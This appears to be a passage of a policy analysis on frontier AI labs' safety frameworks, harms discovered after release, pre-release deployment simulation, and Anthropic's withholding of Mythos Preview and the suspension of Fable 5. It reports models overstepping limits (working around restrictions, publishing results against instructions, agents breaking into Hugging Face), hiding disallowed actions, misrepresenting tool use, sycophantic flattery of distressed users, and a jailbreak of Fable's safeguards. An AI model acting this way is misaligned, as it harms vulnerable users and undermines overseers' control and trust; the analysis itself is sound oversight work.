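OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, marked "Beta", on 18 December 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises it as limiting deployment or development according to risk. OpenAI scored each model's risk from low to critical after accounting for safeguards. It would deploy a model only if the score was medium or lower, and develop it further only if the score was high or lower. The rule was as clear as Anthropic's, but Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) notes that OpenAI called its definitions of the risk levels speculative.

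In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the levels to High and Critical and replaced the scores with its current test, whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also began to describe the safeguards and the evidence for them in separate Safeguards Reports, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents as a guide to deployment decisions. These reports give decision-makers more to examine. But a forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough, and without a clear threshold it is hard to tell whether OpenAI has broken its own rule.

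The same revision added a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

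This clause is tighter than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024, because it requires a rival to have released a model, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was about to reach a threshold. But OpenAI decides whether it has met its own conditions, and the test of overall risk depends on marginal risk, meaning how much risk its model would add to what already exists. If a dangerous model is already on the market, almost any second one will seem to add little.

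In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and a model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company doesn't appear to have published a finished version by early December.

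OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, is the clearest sign of the company's direction. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". These are guidelines for now, but if OpenAI turned them into a rule, the lab best known for iterative deployment would have a stricter condition on training than Anthropic has.

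OpenAI has also adopted Anthropic's argument about acting alone. Altman and Brockman have called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and for developers to show adequate safeguards at each step before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of their post, OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back by itself can lose ground, and that under shared rules each lab would know what its rivals have to do. The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how a lab would pass it.

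### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 as "exploratory". The framework listed abilities to test for, such as fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations, and stronger safeguards that might be needed, depending on the results. The 2025 version added that Google DeepMind's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A year later, Anthropic moved its own condition about rivals from a footnote to the centre of its policy.

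Under the framework Meta published in February 2025, a model posed a critical risk if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so the risk depended partly on what other models and tools could already do. Meta promised to stop development at that level if it couldn't reduce the risk. As of December 2025, xAI's policy had conditions only for halting deployment, so the company could keep training a model at any level of danger without breaking its own policy.

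### Learning or retreat

Karnofsky had defended frequent revision before he worked on version 3.0. In his 2024 article, written for the Carnegie Endowment, he compared if-then commitments to a "minimum viable product", the rough first version that a software company releases and then improves. (He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

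Karnofsky compared AI with other industries that manage risk. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents, and drug regulators can demand trials that measure specific effects. The risks of AI are broader and vaguer, and the most worrying systems don't exist yet. Strong evidence about them may arrive only when they are already dangerous, and mature standards could take decades. Karnofsky thought it unrealistic to stop AI development until then, but unwise to have no rules in the meantime. He wanted companies to publish imperfect policies, try them out and correct them. He asked critics to judge a policy less by its rigour than by how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the open questions. He thought governments would find it harder to revise their rules this way, because every change to a law means another political fight.

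This is iterative deployment applied to the rules, and it has partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and Anthropic's policy pushed it to develop its biological classifiers. Probably neither would have happened if Anthropic had waited for a perfect policy.

But the comparison with software fails for a promise to pause. Users run into bugs every day, so the company learns about them and has a reason to fix them. A promise to pause has no visible effect until it is about to stop the company, which is also when the company has the most reason to decide that the promise was badly designed. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, which is impressive by Karnofsky's standard, but the number of revisions doesn't show whether they strengthened or weakened the promise.

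Many of Anthropic's changes fit both descriptions.

| Change | Why it looks like learning | Why it looks like retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessments every six months instead of three, 2024 | Frequent deadlines left too little time to improve the tests | Anthropic had just missed a deadline |
| Fewer insiders covered by ASL-3, May 2025 | The main threat didn't depend on insiders | ASL-3 came into force the same month |
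| Threshold for automating entry-level research removed, February 2026 | Judging whether a model had crossed it had become too subjective | Crossing it would have required a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks of misalignment |
| General promise to pause removed, February 2026 | One company couldn't build some of the safeguards | The promise existed for exactly that situation |
| Research threshold redefined, July 2026 | It now captures accelerating progress more precisely | AI could speed up research greatly without crossing it if other factors slowed progress |

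The removal of the entry-level threshold is the most troubling of these changes. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which removed the obligation attached to it. Anthropic kept much of the analysis, because it had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its strongest models instead of relying only on its judgement of whether they had crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

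A revision is easier to accept as learning when the company has evidence that the old rule measured the wrong thing, as Anthropic did for the testing schedule, than when the main new fact is that the rule has become burdensome. It also matters whether the replacement could ever make the company pause. Anthropic seems to recognise the danger of weakening commitments because they are hard to meet, since it has promised to avoid making its Roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, but it made no such promise about its thresholds.

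## What has use revealed that testing before release missed?

OpenAI has published several accounts of failures that its own tests missed. The failures differ widely in how quickly the company noticed them and in who suffered.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It had passed the usual checks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release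 measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model and judge how it feels. Some of them thought this one was slightly off. The company went with the numbers over their impressions, and soon said that this was "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe more specific doubts. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. OpenAI had written that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Four said that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back every day, a measure the product team cared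 about. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without formally raising it as a reason to stop, but either way OpenAI had a warning and no rule requiring it to act on such warnings.

Users complained immediately, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Few companies could withdraw a product from that many people in a day, and OpenAI could do so only because it hosted the model.

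OpenAI traced the model's flattery to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

A test could have caught the sycophancy before release, so this case doesn't prove that labs can learn only by releasing models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was "concerning" that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

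After a public failure, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. The main lesson it took was to be more willing to withhold a model.

### Users in mental distress

The rollback restored a version from late March that was also too flattering. Altman said so when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding.

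Altman and other leaders had been receiving strange emails since March from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody ever had. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. The two reporters found nearly 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

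Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

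OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first published estimates of how common such conversations were. The table converts these estimates into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had at about that time. The last two columns compare an updated GPT-5 with the August version.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Fall in poor responses in real use | Good responses on a hard test |
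|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | From 27% to 92% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | From 77% to 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | About 80% | From 50% to 97% |

These people showed signs of distress, and many would have been distressed without ChatGPT. The same person can appear in more than one row. OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations could alter the figures a lot. OpenAI also defined what counted as a good response, and the clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The improvement is probably real, since outside researchers also found GPT-5 safer, but its exact size is uncertain.

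The percentages also suggest that OpenAI did not need hundreds of millions of users to find the problem. In a trial with 100,000 typical users, about 150 a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI would have had to look for those signs, and it had a reason to. In 2020, when the app Replika was using OpenAI's technology to offer AI companions, an OpenAI policy researcher named Gretchen Krueger tested how the model answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

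OpenAI can fairly reply that it learned things from use that it had not learned from Krueger's tests. It says people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more in 2025 than a year earlier. It also ran a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long trial with 981 people. The researchers had wondered whether a more human-sounding voice would make people dependent, and were surprised to find that it made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average, although this may be because lonely people used it more.

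The correction took far longer than the rollback. GPT-5, which was less validating, arrived about five months after the emails to Altman, and the October update about two months after that. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched, then restored it because some paying customers preferred its warmth. OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026, almost a year after the emails, when, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Decoder points out that this could still mean hundreds of thousands of people, and quotes Altman describing a model that some users loved and that "was causing some users harm".

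Mental distress is the hardest problem to fix after release because developers rely on feedback from use to reveal a fault, and in this case users favored the fault. They rated the flattering answers highly, came back more often and protested when OpenAI withdrew the model. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The people harmed were a small minority, and OpenAI didn't count them in its usual measures of success.

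Some of the alleged victims never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his family says conversations with ChatGPT fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge allowed the family's suit against OpenAI to proceed in April 2026. The judge was deciding whether the family could bring parallel suits, not whether ChatGPT was to blame.

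By the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge had ordered that 13 suits against OpenAI over mental health harms be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Part of the increase came from lawyers finding older cases. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules for defective products.

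State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse it of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing. OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), that no system can be perfect and that it has protections for young users that many rivals lack. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

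One of the newer lawsuits suggests that the problem may have outlasted GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT. His family alleges that the chatbot introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he began to express suicidal thoughts. No court has tested this account. But OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, and in February 2026 it was still developing tests that simulate such conversations (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). In describing a feature meant to help recognise risks that emerge only over time, OpenAI also called recognising them a "difficult, long-term challenge".

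Delay alone would not have prevented any of this, because GPT-4o would have passed the same tests six months later. A rule requiring OpenAI to show that the model was safe for vulnerable people might have helped, because somebody would then have had to repeat Krueger's tests. The public record leaves out the people in distress whom ChatGPT steered towards help, and a full judgement of the release would have to include them.

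### A failure found among staff

In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running model whose failures it had caught without a public release. The company's existing tests suited models that work for shorter periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

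Besides writing new tests, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole task and can pause the task. The company then re-ran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be low in severity. It gave no dates for when the failures began or when staff noticed them, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the company detected them.

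Hardly anyone outside OpenAI seems to have been harmed. But in one internal evaluation, the model published some results against its instructions, and other people had used them before OpenAI took them down. The results were harmless, but OpenAI had not released the model that published them. Containment failed far more seriously when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI treated the episode as evidence for iterative deployment, but it is weak evidence for public release, because OpenAI credits the limits and monitoring on use. In a general release, the same failures would have happened on customers' systems, across far more sessions than in a small trial, and pausing access would have interrupted customers' work.

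However, a trial among OpenAI's staff would probably not have revealed how GPT-4o affected people in distress. Employees mostly use a model like this for technical work, and few resemble an isolated teenager looking for someone to confide in. To find that sort of harm, a lab needs a trial with users similar to the people at risk, and it has to watch closely enough to step in.

### Replaying old conversations

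OpenAI has since found a way to learn some of what it would learn from releasing a model before it does so. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds to forecast how common each will be. If OpenAI releases the model, it repeats the measurements on real conversations with it to check the forecast.

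The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways before looking at the real rates, and tested the method on three earlier releases in hindsight. They compared the method with using OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and with assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

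| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the simulation predict whether large changes would be rises or falls? | In 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts |
| Was it closer than assuming no change from the previous model? | For 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 |
| How far off was a typical forecast? | By a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15 |
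| How far off was the worst forecast for GPT-5.4? | By a factor of 21 |
| Did the conversations look like tests to GPT-5.2? | 5.1% did, against 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of ordinary tests |

The last row may be the most valuable, because models now often recognise tests. The second row is less impressive because, on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It was useful mainly when something did change, which is when a lab most needs a warning.

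The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. OpenAI had missed this behavior before releasing GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have caught it. But for GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute the error to differences between the simulation and the live product, some of which they have fixed.

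Rare failures are harder to detect before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a one-in-ten chance of including such a failure. But if 900 million people each had one conversation a week, the model would fail this way about 90 times a week. Replaying ordinary conversations is also a poor way to find what a determined attacker will try, such as the reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

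The simulation also produces only one reply at a time. It might well have caught the flattery in GPT-4o if somebody had told the graders to look for it. It would have been much less likely to show how weeks of flattery change a person's beliefs, because the simulated user never answers the new model.

Deployment Simulation weakens the claim that a lab must release a model to learn how it behaves, because the lab can now learn a good deal beforehand about common failures in familiar kinds of use. But the method uses conversations people had with earlier models, so it depends on earlier releases. Even the public dataset that Williams and colleagues tried as a substitute came from people who were given free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with that dataset, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

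Those earlier users can be a lab's own employees. The researchers also simulated GPT-5.5 using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, with another AI model imitating the tools so that nothing could damage a real system. A lab could therefore hold back its newest model and learn from how people use an older, safer one. It couldn't do so forever, because people's habits change. The rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and its successor, although OpenAI's adjustments to the live product may explain some of this. The method also helps least with a model that can do something quite new, which is when a lab knows least about what to expect.

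### When use trains the next model

Releasing a model can also change its successors in unintended ways. People publish some of what a model writes, and developers later collect that text to train new models. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) shows that this cycle can work as reinforcement learning with a hidden reward.

In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the developer multiplies each output's effect on the model by a reward. If good outputs get a reward of 1 and bad ones get 0, only the good ones affect the model, so training pushes it in the same direction as ordinary training on the good outputs alone. So when users share the answers they like and discard the rest, their choices act as the reward. The researchers prove that this still holds, with suitable weights, when the training data includes outputs from earlier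 versions of the model.

The researchers tested the cycle on a small open model, Qwen3 4B, with 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains. A program checked the model's solutions, and they trained the next version on the correct ones. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many puzzles as it had at the start in two domains, and five times as many in the third.

In that experiment the hidden reward was correctness, which is harmless. Real users may reward flattery, confidence or a willingness to break rules, and the researchers warn that this could work against a model's safety training. They didn't test that, and a large lab filters its data and adds many other kinds of training, so the effect on a commercial model might be small. Still, the GPT-4o update is a worrying precedent. OpenAI had added the thumbs-up reward itself and could remove it within days. If the preference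 had entered the training data through text that millions of people had published, OpenAI would have had no single setting to change, and restoring an older model would not have removed the text from the web.

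## What happened when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its strongest model from the public. It released a successor with added safeguards in June, but switched that model off three days later because of a US government order. Outsiders can check this case better than most, because government testers, security researchers and reporters each examined part of it.

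### The decision to withhold

Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of unusual ability during training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a new model widely. It wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage Anthropic's systems. The review went well, and internal use began on 24 February.

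Anthropic then found that the model could, without human help, discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April it announced that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access for cybersecurity work only. The partners would find and repair flaws in software that many other organisations depend on before attackers had a similar tool.

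No rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from" its Responsible Scaling Policy. It judged the catastrophic risks covered by that policy to be low, and thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It assessed hacking separately. One of the clearest acts of caution by any lab was therefore discretionary, since Anthropic could have released the model without breaking its policy.

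The 24-hour review also looks limited given what Anthropic learned afterwards. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but reported that its models had in rare cases taken clearly disallowed actions and, even more rarely, seemed to hide them. Late in the evaluation, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate what its models could do.

### How far ahead the model was

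The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had the model attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

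OpenAI seemed to catch up almost at once. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 30 April AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same simulation in 2 of 10 attempts.

But *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, points out that the early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the partners had. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a newer version that finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second one, which no earlier model had done. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found the partners' version about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5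 was about 3 months ahead.

Open-weight models, which no lab can monitor or withdraw, are a bigger problem for defenders. In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. With that lag, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November, although AISI warned that open models might not match such a large jump so quickly.

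Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that in June one of them, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, had already matched Mythos at finding bugs. It was much weaker at carrying out an attack, reaching only step 11 of AISI's simulation on average. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, reached step 17 in July, according to the US standards agency NIST, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

| Model | Tested | Complete runs out of 10 | Access |
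|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | April | 3 | Internal version |
| GPT-5.5 | April and May | 2, later 3 | Public, with safeguards |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 | Glasswing partners |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 | Developer planned to publish the weights |

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

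The project achieved much less where others had to fix the flaws. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed about 91% as real flaws and 62% as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

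The table covers open-source flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and fixes come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The later figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | Nearly five months into the project |
|---|---|---|
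| Reported by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Passed on to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 in Anthropic's ledger, 421 on its dashboard |

Garrity couldn't reconcile the two figures for fixes, but even the higher one is under 2% of the flaws Claude reported. Claude also seems to have overrated their severity. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

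These totals leave out repairs that partners made to their own software. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than Anthropic's ledger shows for all the projects it scanned. Partners' work is harder to check, because Anthropic won't describe most of it until users have installed the repairs.

Business customers also used a weaker model that was already generally available, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier to find or less serious, but the comparison suggests that control over the code mattered at least as much as the model's capability.

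### Publicity and privileged access

Altman dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", according to TechCrunch. Within days, OpenAI was restricting access to one of its own models, GPT-5.5-Cyber (Machine Herald, 2026), which makes the charge hard to take entirely seriously.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without releasing the details.

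Epoch AI supports part of this criticism. It sees a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but no clear advance in finding them. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos produced five findings in curl, a heavily audited code library, but only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the AI tools the project had used before.

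Mythos Preview generally produced fewer false positives than earlier models, and it led in exploiting flaws in both AISI's tests and Anthropic's. Anthropic surely benefited from headlines about a model too dangerous to sell, but the model also posed a real danger.

Restricting access favoured large organisations, almost by design. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose a few hundred partners, because a repair by a large supplier protects all its customers once they install it. But small companies with their own software got no direct help from the model, and Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations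 and individuals would probably need tools like this. Axios cites a report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access, on national security grounds.

### The release of Claude Fable 5

In the same 2 June announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards good enough for a general release. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

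Anthropic had said the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, since attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. It probably didn't solve that problem in a week, and for Fable it gave up a lot of precision. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set its classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, with a much wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. In the month before the release, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

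*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, as saying that the company released Fable because it felt more confident in its guardrails. Anthropic said at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable, without the weaker model taking over. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the release, and Fable cost twice as much to use as its previous best public model. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to stop waiting, though neither fact shows that money decided the date.

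The safeguards had to be good because the underlying model was dangerous. In a recent test, Mythos wrote an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic reported that before the launch, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses. But InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* notes that AISI had made progress towards one.

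### Nineteen days offline

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, told the White House that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and a source close to the company said officials had not objected.

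On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m., the export-control order on foreign nationals arrived, covering even Anthropic's foreign staff. The company cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality. Willison's (2026) post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, named after Anthropic's notice, includes the log of a script that had been sending Fable a greeting every minute and stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

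Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the finding mattered. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tried eight other models, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who read it and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the research. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

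Anthropic has the stronger argument about actual harm, because the researchers could have got everything Fable gave them from older models, and the government didn't specify its concern in its letter. But the government had some reason to be nervous. Anthropic's case for releasing Fable depended on its safeguards, and outsiders had got past one of them within about two days. Officials couldn't immediately tell whether this was a small gap or the first sign of a large one. A voluntary pause of a few days to find out might have harmed Anthropic less than what followed.

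On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

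The correction made the product somewhat worse. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier blocked more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also had basic biology questions blocked.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and quicker warnings about jailbreaks. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's discovery would have scored very low on added ability, according to Anthropic's evidence. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a "fragile truce".

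### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government's request that OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6 became public on 25 June, while Fable was offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. The next day OpenAI opened a limited preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

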